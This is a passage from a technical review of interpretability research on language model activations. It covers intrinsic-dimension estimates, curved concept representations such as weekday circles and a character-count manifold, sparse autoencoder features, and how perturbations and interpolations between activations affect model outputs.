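*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) is the widest survey. They gave 28 models multiple-choice questions about topics such as news, film reviews and causal reasoning, along with simple arithmetic and number-comparison tasks, and estimated the dimension of the activations at the last token of each prompt. The estimates ranged from about 5 to 38, and TwoNN, GRIDE and both versions of the Levina–Bickel estimator showed similar trends. Most of the detailed numbers describe the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream, not the stream itself. The stream's estimated dimension varied more smoothly across layers.

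In January 2026, *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduced the mid-depth peak with longer sequences of 100 words from Wikipedia. In every model, the dimension was orders of magnitude below the number of entries. The designs compare as follows:

| Source | Models | Entries per activation | Sampled activations | Sample size | Estimator | Estimate |
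|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni | 3 OPT models | 1,024 to 4,096 | Last token, all layers | 10,000 to 50,000 per dataset | Simplex skewness | Mostly under 100 (highest layer) |
| Cheng, Doimo and colleagues | 5 models, 6.5 to 8 billion parameters | 4,096 | Last token, residual stream, all layers | 10,000 per partition | GRIDE | On the order of 10 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 28 models | Mostly 768 to 4,096 | Last token of a question, MLP output and residual stream | 872 to 7,600 per question set | Mainly GRIDE | 5 to 38 |
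| *Tracing the complexity profiles* | Several, including OLMo, Pythia and Qwen | Over 3,500 | Last token, all layers | 10,000 per split | TwoNN | Orders of magnitude below the number of entries |

Mabrok also measured six models with 768 to 2,048 entries per activation. In each model, the highest TwoNN estimate for any layer was between 19 and 22, or 1 to 3 per cent of the number of entries. This close agreement fits the idea that the text determines the dimension. But the true dimension may not be near 20, because an estimator with the same bias for every model would also give similar estimates. Joshi and colleagues had already covered 28 models, although Mabrok describes the six-model comparison as the most comprehensive across architectures to date.

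### How sample size and scale affect the estimates

All the neighbour-based estimators assume that a point's neighbours are close enough for the manifold to look flat and evenly filled. This assumption is hard to meet in 20 dimensions. If 10,000 points evenly fill a ball, a smaller ball inside it needs 65 per cent of the full radius to contain two of them. Joshi and colleagues compared the 20th and 40th neighbours, and their smallest question set had 872 prompts. A ball containing 40 of 872 points would need 86 per cent of the full radius. At these distances, an estimate reflects the shape of the whole cloud more than the surroundings of a point.

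Adding data brings neighbouring points closer together very slowly. In 20 dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about a million times as many points. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni tested convergence on the last layer of the largest OPT model by varying the sample from about 200 to 50,000 activations. The estimates rose at first and seemed to level off at around 10,000. But in 20 dimensions, going from 10,000 to 50,000 points brings neighbours only about 8 per cent closer, so the test shows that the estimate is stable over a narrow range of scales, but not what the set of activations looks like at much finer ones.

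The errors can go in either direction. According to Valeriani and colleagues, noise spreads points in every direction at small distances, which makes TwoNN overestimate the dimension. They therefore ran TwoNN on random subsets of half, a quarter and an eighth of the data, and reported the results for a quarter because the estimate changed least around that size. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues similarly varied k and chose by eye a value at which the estimate was stable.

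In high dimensions, estimates are usually too low. This underestimation starts above about ten dimensions, according to the literature that Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni cite. In a rough calculation for 10,000 Gaussian points, TwoNN should return about 18 if the points vary equally in 20 directions, about 50 for 100 directions, and about 400 for 4,096. Underestimation alone therefore cannot explain the measured values, because activations that varied equally in all 4,096 directions would have given far higher ones. But an estimate of 50 could easily come from a set with 100 dimensions.

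Points can also lie far from the manifold even when the estimated dimension is low. Suppose every point in the 20-dimensional Gaussian cloud gets an additional random component, spread evenly over the other 4,076 directions and half as long as the point's typical distance from the centre. The cloud now has variance in all 4,096 directions, but TwoNN would still return only about 35, because the addition increases all distances by nearly the same amount and barely changes which neighbours are closest. For a conjecture about mapping activations back, distance from the manifold matters as much as dimension, since even the best denoiser moves points only part of the way back to a thick set.

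One control would be to run the same estimator on an equal number of synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance. If the synthetic activations gave an equally low estimate, the low estimate would reflect only how unevenly variance is spread across directions, which PCA already measures. A clearly lower estimate for the real activations would be evidence of additional structure, such as curvature or clusters.

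### Which activations enter the sample

The studies in the table all use the last token's activation because it is the only one that can depend on the whole sequence, and because the model uses it to predict the next token. This gives one point per text, and the points are roughly independent. The sample does not show whether activations at other positions lie on the same set. The perturbation experiments on GPT-2 small also replaced the last token's activation, so both kinds of evidence concern the same position.

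Using every token creates a different problem, because points from the same answer share most of their context. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applied the Levina–Bickel estimator with k = 20 to activations from a model answering 50 school mathematics problems, with up to 30 generated tokens each, or at most 1,500 points. If a point's nearest neighbours mostly come from the same answer, the estimate describes how activations change within an answer, and it may be much lower than the dimension of the set of activations from all answers.

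The choice of prompts can also limit the dimension. In the arithmetic task that Joshi and colleagues used, the addition prompts differ only in two numbers, one from 0 to 99 and the other from 1 to 50, as do the multiplication prompts. A low estimate for such prompts is weak evidence about ordinary text. Their multiple-choice prompts vary more, but all end with "Answer:", so the activations lack the variation that comes from having different words at the last position. By the last layer, the model also needs to distinguish only a few possible answers. On film reviews, the estimate at that layer was 9.4 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and 18.6 for the base version, and the instruction-tuned version answered far more of the questions correctly.

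The estimates from Cheng, Doimo and colleagues are more informative about ordinary text. Their sequences came from books, Wikipedia and a broad web corpus, and stopped after 20 tokens, so the last token could be any kind of word. But 10,000 sequences are a tiny sample of what a language model can read, and a rare subject or language may add directions of variation that hardly affect the average.

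### Low estimates without a single manifold

A dimension estimator returns a number even when the data don't form a manifold. Suppose a model has four features, each with its own direction perpendicular to the others, and exactly two are active at a time with varying positive strengths. Each of the six possible pairs gives a flat two-dimensional sheet. TwoNN would return about 2, which is the correct dimension at almost every point. But three sheets meet along each feature's direction, like pages at the spine of a book, so the whole set is not a manifold.

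The same applies to superposition on a larger scale. Each combination of active features would give one flat piece, and the whole set would consist of an enormous number of intersecting pieces. Whether an estimator would recover the dimension of the pieces depends on how features occur together. If no two activations in the sample share a combination, the nearest neighbours lie on different pieces and the estimate may be much higher than the dimension of a piece. If a few common features account for most of the variance, the estimate may be lower. Because of these possible errors and the underestimation above ten dimensions, the measured values do not rule out the hundred or so active features that Heimersheim and Mendel guessed for GPT-2 small.

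Averaging can also hide variation in dimension across points. If half the points lie on a 5-dimensional manifold and half on a separate 50-dimensional one, TwoNN returns about 9 for the whole sample, even if it works perfectly on each manifold alone. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni note earlier evidence that language representations lie on separable manifolds, but assume a single manifold for simplicity. Local estimates would be more informative than a single number per layer.

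### The objection from token embeddings

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson et al., 2025) is the most direct test of the manifold assumption so far, and it examined the input token embeddings of four language models, including GPT-2.

Their test applies the growth law used in TwoNN to one token at a time. It counts how many other tokens lie within a radius r of that token and plots the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a smooth, evenly filled manifold with little curvature, the count grows as r^d, so the plot is a straight line with slope d. For example, if a token has 10 neighbours within one unit of distance and 80 within two, the slope is 3. A significant change in slope is evidence against the hypothesis at that token. The test gives each token a p-value, which is the probability of a change in slope at least as large as the one observed if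 the token's neighbourhood were a manifold with low curvature.

Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall as the radius grows but not to rise. A thick thread, for example, looks three-dimensional at distances smaller than its width and one-dimensional at larger ones. They call the general version of this structure a fiber bundle. They found tokens that violated each hypothesis, and they rejected the manifold hypothesis for some tokens in all four models.

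A single genuine violation would refute the strict claim that all embeddings lie on one smooth manifold of low curvature. Beyond that, its importance depends on how common violations are. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so even if the hypothesis were true everywhere, testing each token at a threshold of p = 0.001 would flag about 50 of them by chance without a correction for multiple tests. A rejection may mean that the embeddings cross or branch near the token, but it may instead mean that they are unevenly dense or lie on a manifold that bends sharply. Uneven density and sharp bends would violate the assumptions of the dimension estimators without ruling out a manifold.

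One reply is that embeddings are a poor guide to activations in later layers. There are only as many embeddings as tokens in the vocabulary, whereas a later activation also depends on the preceding text and can take vastly more values. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They found that sequences that were nearest neighbours around the layer where dimension peaks tended to be far apart at the input layer. The middle layers had thus thoroughly rearranged the cloud of activations, so later layers need not preserve the shape it had at the input.

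But rearranging a set does not by itself make it smooth. If a layer acts as a smooth map that sends different points to different points, a crossing in its input remains a crossing in its output. Mabrok's expectation that later layers organize activations into a single manifold would therefore need its own test, using growth curves around individual activations at those layers. The same shortage of close neighbours that limits the dimension estimators would limit this test.

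Bernas and colleagues adopt a second reply, which assumes only local manifolds instead of a single one. Exceptions would then be expected at tokens where these manifolds meet. This version is more plausible, and it is compatible with the mapping-back proposal if displacements are small. It is also harder to refute, because any irregular token can be explained as a place where local manifolds meet. To make it testable, a researcher would have to specify in advance how large the local manifolds are and how often they meet.

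There is therefore good evidence for a weak form of the conjecture's first claim. In the middle and late layers of many models, last-token activations vary mainly in tens of dimensions, or perhaps one or two hundred, at the distances that samples of about 10,000 texts can resolve. The evidence does not show that the activations lie near one smooth manifold, and the thickness of the set is largely unknown. The uncertainty about dimension matters little for random perturbations, because even if the set had 200 dimensions, a uniformly random perturbation in a 4,096-dimensional space would have only about 5 per cent of its squared length along the set.

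## Curved structures that represent single concepts

Dimension estimates for a whole collection of texts combine everything that varies between those texts. Other researchers fix a task, vary one quantity, such as the day of the week, and look at the shape the activations form. This shows curvature much more clearly but covers only a small part of what an activation represents.

### Circles for days and months

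Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one direction. They exclude two-dimensional features whose coordinates vary independently, because each of these is two separate features, and those that consist of parts that are never active together. A circle's coordinates depend on each other however one rotates the axes, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values.

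Engels and colleagues searched for such structures with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a positively weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many researchers treat these directions as candidate features. The team grouped similar directions and plotted what each group reconstructed. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The radius varied with how strongly the activation represented the concept, so the full shape is closer to a cone, with one coordinate for the day, for example, and another for intensity.

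The researchers tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation at the starting day's token to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

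### How a model counts the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model uses a curve. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it must compute the current line's length and whether the next word will fit. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150.

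The 150 averages formed a twisting curve. Its intrinsic dimension is one, but capturing 95 per cent of the variance took six principal components. Individual activations follow the curve only roughly. Classifiers that predicted the count from single activations had a typical error of five characters.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the bending as a compromise between keeping counts distinguishable and using few dimensions. If the counts lay on a straight line, far enough apart to distinguish, activations for high counts would be much longer than those for low ones. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct and activations similar in length.

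The compromise has a side effect called ringing, which a closed curve in five dimensions can illustrate. Let the point at angle θ be:

v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

Every such vector has length 1, and the cosine similarity of two points separated by an angle Δ is:

(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

The similarity between two points falls from 1 at Δ = 0 to zero at 72 degrees and −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Ideally, all distant points would have a similarity of zero, but five dimensions are too few for that. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with similarity turning negative at moderate distances along the curve and positive again further away. They regard this ringing as the geometric counterpart of interference between features in superposition.

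Later layers use the curve to detect the end of a line. The model represents the line width on a similar curve at newline tokens. An attention head compares two tokens by applying a linear map to each and taking the dot product of the results. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose maps twist one curve relative to the other, so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The dot product is then large when only a few characters remain on the line.

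The five-dimensional example shows why this needs a curve. Rotating the cos θ and sin θ coordinates by an angle δ, and the cos 2θ and sin 2θ coordinates by 2δ, is a linear map that turns v(θ) into v(θ + δ), so it slides the whole curve along itself. If the model stored count and width as single numbers, the dot product would multiply them, and the result would not peak where they are close.

A single boundary head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

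Two interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace containing the curve at one early layer, the model's predictions changed greatly only where the next token was a newline. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they also subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for a different count. Making this change only within the six dimensions was enough to alter the line-breaking prediction.

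Neither intervention tests whether layers map activations back onto the curve. Removing the subspace moves an activation off the curve but also erases the count, so even a layer that returned the activation to the curve would have no information at that position about the correct point on it.

### Many feature directions along one curve

The same model's sparse dictionary contained ten features for the character count. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlapped, so usually two features were active at once. Combinations of neighbouring features closely reproduced the 150 averages, with slight kinks near the feature directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports features with similar hill-shaped responses in openly available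 models, and that automatically generated labels often left out their role in counting.

Suppose the dictionary has seven directions in the plane of a circle of radius 1, each pointing to one day of the week. Adjacent directions are about 51 degrees apart, so the point on the circle halfway between Monday and Tuesday is 0.555 times the Monday direction plus 0.555 times the Tuesday direction. The two weights and the angle both describe this vector, and the activation alone gives no reason to prefer either description.

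*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examined more concepts, using activations at the last token in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Days formed a circle and years a helix. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface on which hue ran in a circle and lightness also varied, and geographical coordinates formed a branching tree. Temperature, age, formality and sentence length each lay along a line. The paper calls all of these manifolds, but describes the term as partly convention and partly hope.

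To test whether these shapes affect the output, the researchers patched activations along the shapes' principal components. For each concept tested, they kept enough components to cover 90 per cent of the variance, sorted the prompts into 5 to 10 bins by value, and found the average position of each bin. They then moved the activation of one mid-range prompt in small steps between neighbouring averages. For temperature, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" after "which is" changed smoothly and in the expected order. Because the steps ran in straight lines between the averages, this shows that position within these components affects the output, but not that the model distinguishes points on the curve from points slightly off it.

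They also trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on 500 million tokens to see how dictionaries represent these shapes. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of directions exceeded the dimension of the subspace containing a curve, although a small fixed group of directions could in principle span that subspace and represent every point on the curve. The researchers call this dilution, because the representation is spread across many overlapping and partly redundant directions. Among the directions for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

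Different autoencoders learned quite different directions, but the combined activity of each one's features gave very similar coordinates on a given manifold. This suggests that the curve is more stable than any one direction in the dictionary. For colours, days and temperature, statistics on which features were active together revealed which ones belonged to the same concept, but the similarity between their directions did not. A search that groups similar directions, like the one Engels and colleagues used, can therefore miss some curves.

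Feature directions that cover a curve in this way also point partly along it. In the weekday example, if we start at Monday's point and push in the Tuesday direction, 61 per cent of the push's squared length lies along the circle. If the circle is part of the natural set, even a model that only denoises would therefore respond more to this push than to a random one.

### Whether the weekday circle is continuous

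Engels and colleagues offered some evidence that Mistral 7B uses the arcs between the seven weekday averages. The averages could lie on a circle even if the model didn't use the arcs. But the phrase "very early" shifted a weekday's activation toward the previous day, and "very late" shifted it toward the next, as if the circle represented continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute this interpretation, mainly with experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They varied the clock time in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." and found that 99.8 per cent of the variation among the hourly averages lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, changing the time moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts.

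They then took prompts that ended just before an hour was named and moved the activation along the circle, halfway to the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance along an early–late direction outside the circle's plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours, so the model evidently represents the time of day, but not on the arcs between days.

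The arcs don't represent uncertainty between days either. When a sentence said that a flight leaves "usually" on one day and "sometimes" on another, the activation moved toward the circle's centre along the radius through one of the two days. Activations for evenly balanced statements were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than those for definite statements.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that Llama represents the weekdays as seven separate states arranged in a circle. When they moved the layer-2 activation around the circle at constant speed, later activations changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between. Doing the same at layer 28 changed the output more smoothly, which they attribute to the shorter path from that layer to the output scores. Smooth changes in the output are therefore weak evidence that a model uses the intermediate points.

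The result may not apply to other concepts. Weekdays take only seven discrete values, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. This is less of a concern for the character-count curve, because Gurnee and colleagues had an average from real text for every whole number from 1 to 150, which left no comparable gaps to fill by interpolation.

For weekdays, though, a point on the fitted circle can be far from every natural activation. If later layers move activations toward natural ones, they should move a point between Monday and Tuesday along the circle toward one of the two days. An experimenter who assumed that every point on the circle was natural would classify this as tangential movement and miss the correction.

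### A concept's curve and the set of all natural activations

A curve for one concept is weak evidence that natural activations as a whole are low-dimensional because, as with the arithmetic prompts, the template limits what can vary. For example, "They are {age} years old." has only one blank. The order of the points, how the curve bends, and its effect on the output are still real findings.

Ordinary text also moves activations off the curve. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. Even within the plane of the circle, activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii. The preceding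 text therefore mainly shifts all seven days together, so an activation can lie far from the average circle even when it comes from ordinary text.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes a simple model of this, in which each activation is a sum of points on the manifolds of several concepts. Engels and colleagues had proposed a similar picture, and neither paper establishes that real networks follow it exactly. Suppose that two concepts have circles of radius R and r in perpendicular planes. An activation is then:

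(R cos θ, R sin θ, r cos φ, r sin φ)

The set of all such activations is a two-dimensional surface, a torus. Changing φ moves the activation perpendicular to the first concept's circle but keeps it on the torus. More generally, if the concepts vary independently, the dimensions of their manifolds add up. The full set of activations can therefore have dozens or hundreds of dimensions even if each concept's manifold is a one-dimensional curve.

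The example also shows that averaging activations can give a point off the torus. If φ varies evenly, averaging over it gives (R cos θ, R sin θ, 0, 0), which is a distance r from the nearest point on the torus. With a hundred other concepts of the same size, the distance would be 10r. The curve of averages may therefore contain no natural activations. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem in their patching experiment by adding the difference between two averages to an existing activation. This moves the activation along a shifted copy of the curve and leaves the other concepts unchanged.

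A layer that moved every activation onto the count curve would erase all other information about the text. The mapping-back conjecture requires a return only to the whole set of natural activations, and a concept curve gives just one or two of the directions tangent to that set. Testing the conjecture requires a push that leaves the whole set. Even a push perpendicular to the curves of all the concepts in a text may not leave it, because the push may add a concept that the text doesn't contain and lead to the natural activation of a different text.

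## What small perturbations do to the output

The easiest way to push an activation off the natural set is to add random noise. Researchers have mostly measured the effect on the model's predictions or its last layer. The main experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now old, but later work on newer models builds on their central finding.

### Plateaus around natural activations

In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel measured the plateau of about 40 degrees mentioned earlier in GPT-2 small, using ten-token excerpts of web text. They started from natural or synthetic activations and moved in small steps toward a random synthetic target, either in a straight line or by rotation. After each step, they compared the model's prediction with its prediction at the starting point. Only the natural starting points had a plateau.

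A rotation of 40 degrees has a small effect, but it moves a vector by 2 sin 20°, or 0.68 times its length. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, give a typical length of 56 at this point in the model, so the vector moves about 38 units. That is close to the average distance from a natural activation to a random target, which was about 40.

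Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the straight-line version on 1,000 prompts. On average, the KL divergence rose fastest after the activation had moved 29 units. If both vectors have a length of 56, this corresponds to a rotation of about 30 degrees, so 40 degrees may be somewhat high for a typical plateau.

Heimersheim and Mendel found that perturbations spread uniformly over all directions had much less effect than perturbations with the same covariance as natural activations. The manifold conjecture predicts this, as the flat example from earlier shows. Suppose natural activations have variance 1 in 20 directions and 0.01 in the other 4,076. Uniform noise then has about 0.5 per cent of its squared length in the 20 main directions, while noise with matching covariance has about 33 per cent. For perturbations of equal length, the tangential part of the matched noise is about eight times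 as long. But a network with larger weights for directions with more variance would show the same difference without moving activations back onto a manifold.

Random noise is also an easy test, since an optimizer can find small perturbations that control a model's output.

### How flat the plateaus are

Part of the plateau in the KL divergence comes from the measure itself. Suppose a model gives two words a 50 per cent chance each, and a perturbation raises the logit of one of them by s. The divergence is then:

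KL = log cosh(s/2)

For small s this is about s²/8, and for large s it grows linearly with s. A shift of 0.4 gives 0.02, while a shift of 4 gives 1.33, 67 times as much. So even a network that passed on every perturbation in full would produce a curve that starts flat and then climbs. Giglemiani and colleagues perturbed GPT-2 small just before the unembedding, where no layers remain to correct anything, and the curve still looked like a step.

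The L2 distance in the last layer doesn't have this problem, and it shows a less pronounced plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the distance rises linearly before the jump, with a slope that varies from case to case. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) perturbed the model further up, at the input to its seventh block, and an earlier version of their study also reports a linear rise for small perturbations. The output therefore responds weakly on a plateau, but even small perturbations have some effect.

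This is consistent with the conjecture, because the ideal denoiser from earlier would also produce a straight line. It removes the normal part of a displacement and passes on most of the tangential part. A completely flat line would require the layers to undo the whole displacement, including the part along the manifold.

Giglemiani and colleagues also found the contrast between natural and synthetic starting points in the L2 distance. Natural activations could move further toward a random target than synthetic ones before the distance in the last layer reached 20. These L2 measurements all come from the end of the model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoid the last layer in their 2026 experiments because it behaves atypically, so the exact slopes may not hold for earlier layers.

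The comparison with synthetic activations is essential, because every network has plateaus in a trivial sense. Nonaka (2026), in *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, a thesis proposal, offers a formal definition. Let f(x) be the output for an activation x. The plateau of an activation a, with tolerance r, is:

P_r(a) = the connected part of {x : ‖f(x) − f(a)‖ < r} that contains a

Because a network is a continuous function, every activation, natural or synthetic, is surrounded by a region in which the output changes by less than r. Nonaka notes that this also holds for untrained networks. Only differences in the size of these regions can therefore be evidence of anything the model has learned.

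### Whether correct behaviour explains the plateaus

Lawrence Chan objected to Heimersheim and Mendel that plateaus should appear in any model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions. He gave the example of an exam question preceded by different sets of five worked examples. The activations will be similar but not identical, and the correct answer is the same each time, so a good model's output can't vary much across the different sets. A synthetic vector corresponds to no text, so nothing in training would make the output stable around it.

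He also argues that the effect of a push depends on its direction. In 768 dimensions, a random push typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any given feature direction, so it barely changes the feature values that later layers read. A push along a feature direction changes that feature's value by the full length of the push.

This kind of spreading can't explain why synthetic activations lack plateaus. The argument from correct behaviour does distinguish synthetic activations from natural ones, but it covers only differences that occur between texts. Swapping one set of worked examples for another moves the activation from one natural point to another. Random noise mostly moves it to points that no text produces, and correct behaviour on text doesn't constrain what the model does there. Chan's argument therefore needs the further assumption that insensitivity to natural variation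 extends to unnatural variation, which is close to what the conjecture is meant to explain.

In his reply, Heimersheim considered the possibility that the model's preferred word was so much more probable than the others that noise could not change it, but he thought the KL divergence would then have behaved differently. He also ruled out an effect of the final conversion into probabilities. The remaining explanation was the layers between the perturbation and the output, which might dampen noise through thresholds, such as those of ReLU neurons. He concluded that explaining the results still requires some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind that the theory of superposition predicts.

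### Moving from one prompt to another

Janiak and colleagues replaced the random targets with natural ones. One of their pairs of prompts is "The house at the end of the street was very", for which the top prediction is "quiet", and "The house at the end of the street was in", for which it is "a". The experiment has four steps:

1. Run both prompts and record the last token's activation after the first layer. Call it A for "very" and B for "in".
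2. Run the first prompt again, but replace A with the mixture A + α(B − A), where α is between 0 and 1.
3. Measure the L2 distance d(α) between the activation after the last layer and the one from the unpatched run.
4. Repeat for 50 evenly spaced values of α, and divide every distance by d(1), so that the curve runs from 0 to 1.

Because the prompts differ only in their last token, the patched run at α = 1 is the same as an ordinary run on the second prompt. As α increased from 0 to 1 in Qwen2-0.5B, the output stayed nearly constant at first, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. The difference in score between the two top predictions changed in a similar way.

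Two other dissimilar pairs gave the same shape, but three similar pairs, including one that described a cloud of "mist" or "dust" rising from a book, gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the activations of dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions, while those of similar prompts share one. Similar and dissimilar pairs differed less in larger Qwen2 models. They suggest this is because more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

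A mixture that is still one-fifth A produces nearly the same output as B alone. Experiments with random targets can't show this flat stretch near B. Giglemiani and colleagues, who saw most jumps in GPT-2 small between 30 and 70 per cent of the way, propose that the model treats the smaller share of the mixture as noise. This would fit layers that move the mixture toward the nearer natural activation. But a steep switch late in the model that responds to whether the mixture is closer to "very" or "in" could give the same curve without moving the activation toward either.

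If there is such a switch, it probably involves more than one neuron. Janiak and colleagues counted how many of the last layer's MLP gates, which control how much each hidden unit contributes, changed sign between the two ends of an interpolation. Hundreds or thousands typically did, although the output jumped only once. Stable regions therefore appear to be much larger than polytopes, the regions in which a network with on–off neurons acts as a single linear map.

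To study size and training, they used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token excerpts from English books and measured the steepest slope of each curve. A straight line has a slope of 1 throughout, while a slope of 10 means the output briefly changes at ten times its average rate. The median steepest slope increased with size in two model families, OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (0.5 to 7 billion). Untrained models gave nearly straight lines. The curves sharpened during training, though this levelled off sooner in the smaller OLMo model. The transformer design alone therefore does not produce the stable regions, and models learn them during training.

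Janiak and colleagues saw the same development in maps of two-dimensional slices through OLMo-7B's activation space. They coloured each point by how closely its output matched the outputs of three natural activations. The colours blended smoothly before training and later formed solid patches with narrow borders. In some slices a patch seemed to split as training continued, so training may have added regions as well as sharpened the boundaries of existing ones.

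Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and they don't explain why Gemma differs. Gemma models also write coherent text, so either the method misses their stable regions or a language model can write coherently without them.

It is less clear that the regions correspond to meaning. Among the pairs of excerpts that Janiak and colleagues examined in Qwen2-0.5B, those with a steepest slope below 1.2 always ended in the same token. For example, one pair ended "And when the" and "how much I am in the". The pairs with slopes above 10 ended in different tokens. The researchers take this as support for a link with meaning, but the matching excerpts have little in common except their last word. After a single layer, an activation may represent that word and not much else. The similar pairs with different last words count against this simpler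 explanation, but there were only three, and the researchers chose them by hand.

Replacing the activation after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, where it can contain more context, gave smoother curves that still jumped near the middle. A further complication with the unrelated pairs is that at α = 1 the patched run combines the first excerpt's context with the second excerpt's last activation, which may not occur together in any real text.

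### When the direction of a push matters

A second result from Heimersheim and Mendel seemed to favour feature-specific error correction. Moving a natural activation toward another natural activation changed the prediction sooner than moving it toward a synthetic one. They reasoned that two natural activations differ in a few hundred features, so the push along each feature is large enough to pass the threshold at which the network reacts. A push toward a synthetic activation is spread over many more features, so the push along each one is smaller.

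Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in this comparison. Let x be the original activation and x′ the target. A step of size α toward the target gives:

x + α(x′ − x) = (1 − α)x + αx′

Halfway from x to another activation, everything that x represented has lost half its strength. The experiment therefore weakens the original text's features while adding new ones, and can't separate the two effects. Lee and Heimersheim instead perturbed x along the difference between two other activations, x′ − x″, which doesn't contain x. They tested this on about 2 million tokens of web text.

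On average, directions computed by subtracting the original activation changed the prediction more than directions computed without subtracting it. Without the subtraction, natural and synthetic directions had almost the same effect. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in the second result and that the choice of baseline might explain much of it.

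The result isn't refuted either. Lee and Heimersheim averaged the divergence over all tokens, which can hide differences in where individual curves start to rise. The difference between two natural activations also contains negative amounts of features, which may not represent anything in the model. Giglemiani and colleagues also found an earlier jump toward natural targets, but their experiment has the same flaw because they subtracted the original activation. Later studies give better evidence on this point by testing other candidate feature directions. Heimersheim's note does not withdraw the finding that natural activations have plateaus and synthetic ones don't. In that comparison, the experiment subtracted both kinds of starting point in the same way.

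The improved baseline also partly resolves a puzzle about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose reconstructions of activations always contain some error. In early 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small's residual stream with their SAE reconstructions. This changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing them with random points at the same distance from the original activations. He called the errors pathological because they seemed to lie in directions to which the model is unusually sensitive.

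Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that SAE errors are more harmful than uniform noise. When they replaced the noise with differences between synthetic activations with natural covariance, the gap almost disappeared at the layer they studied most, though results varied considerably between layers. This suggests that much of the gap arose because uniform noise is unusually harmless, while SAE errors are about as harmful as other errors in directions where activations normally vary. Perturbations along individual SAE feature directions also had more effect than uniform noise, but whether they had more effect than the synthetic differences depended on the SAE. Features from SAEs that use fewer features per activation had larger effects, possibly because they lie closer to the directions with the most variance.

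End-to-end SAEs are a variant trained so that their reconstructions preserve the model's predictions. These reconstructions can lie far from the original activation and still give almost the same output. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the error of such a reconstruction, the KL divergence stayed low up to a perturbation length of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, two natural activations at this layer are on average 82 apart. The earlier version of the study suggests that these SAEs use space outside the region that activations typically occupy. If so, an activation can be far from the natural set with almost no effect on the output.

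### Activations assembled from features

If plateaus exist because only a few features are active at a time, a vector built from a similar number of features should have a plateau too. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this with vectors made from SAE features. Natural activations in GPT-2 small had about 21 active SAE features on average, and the strongest accounted for about half of the total.

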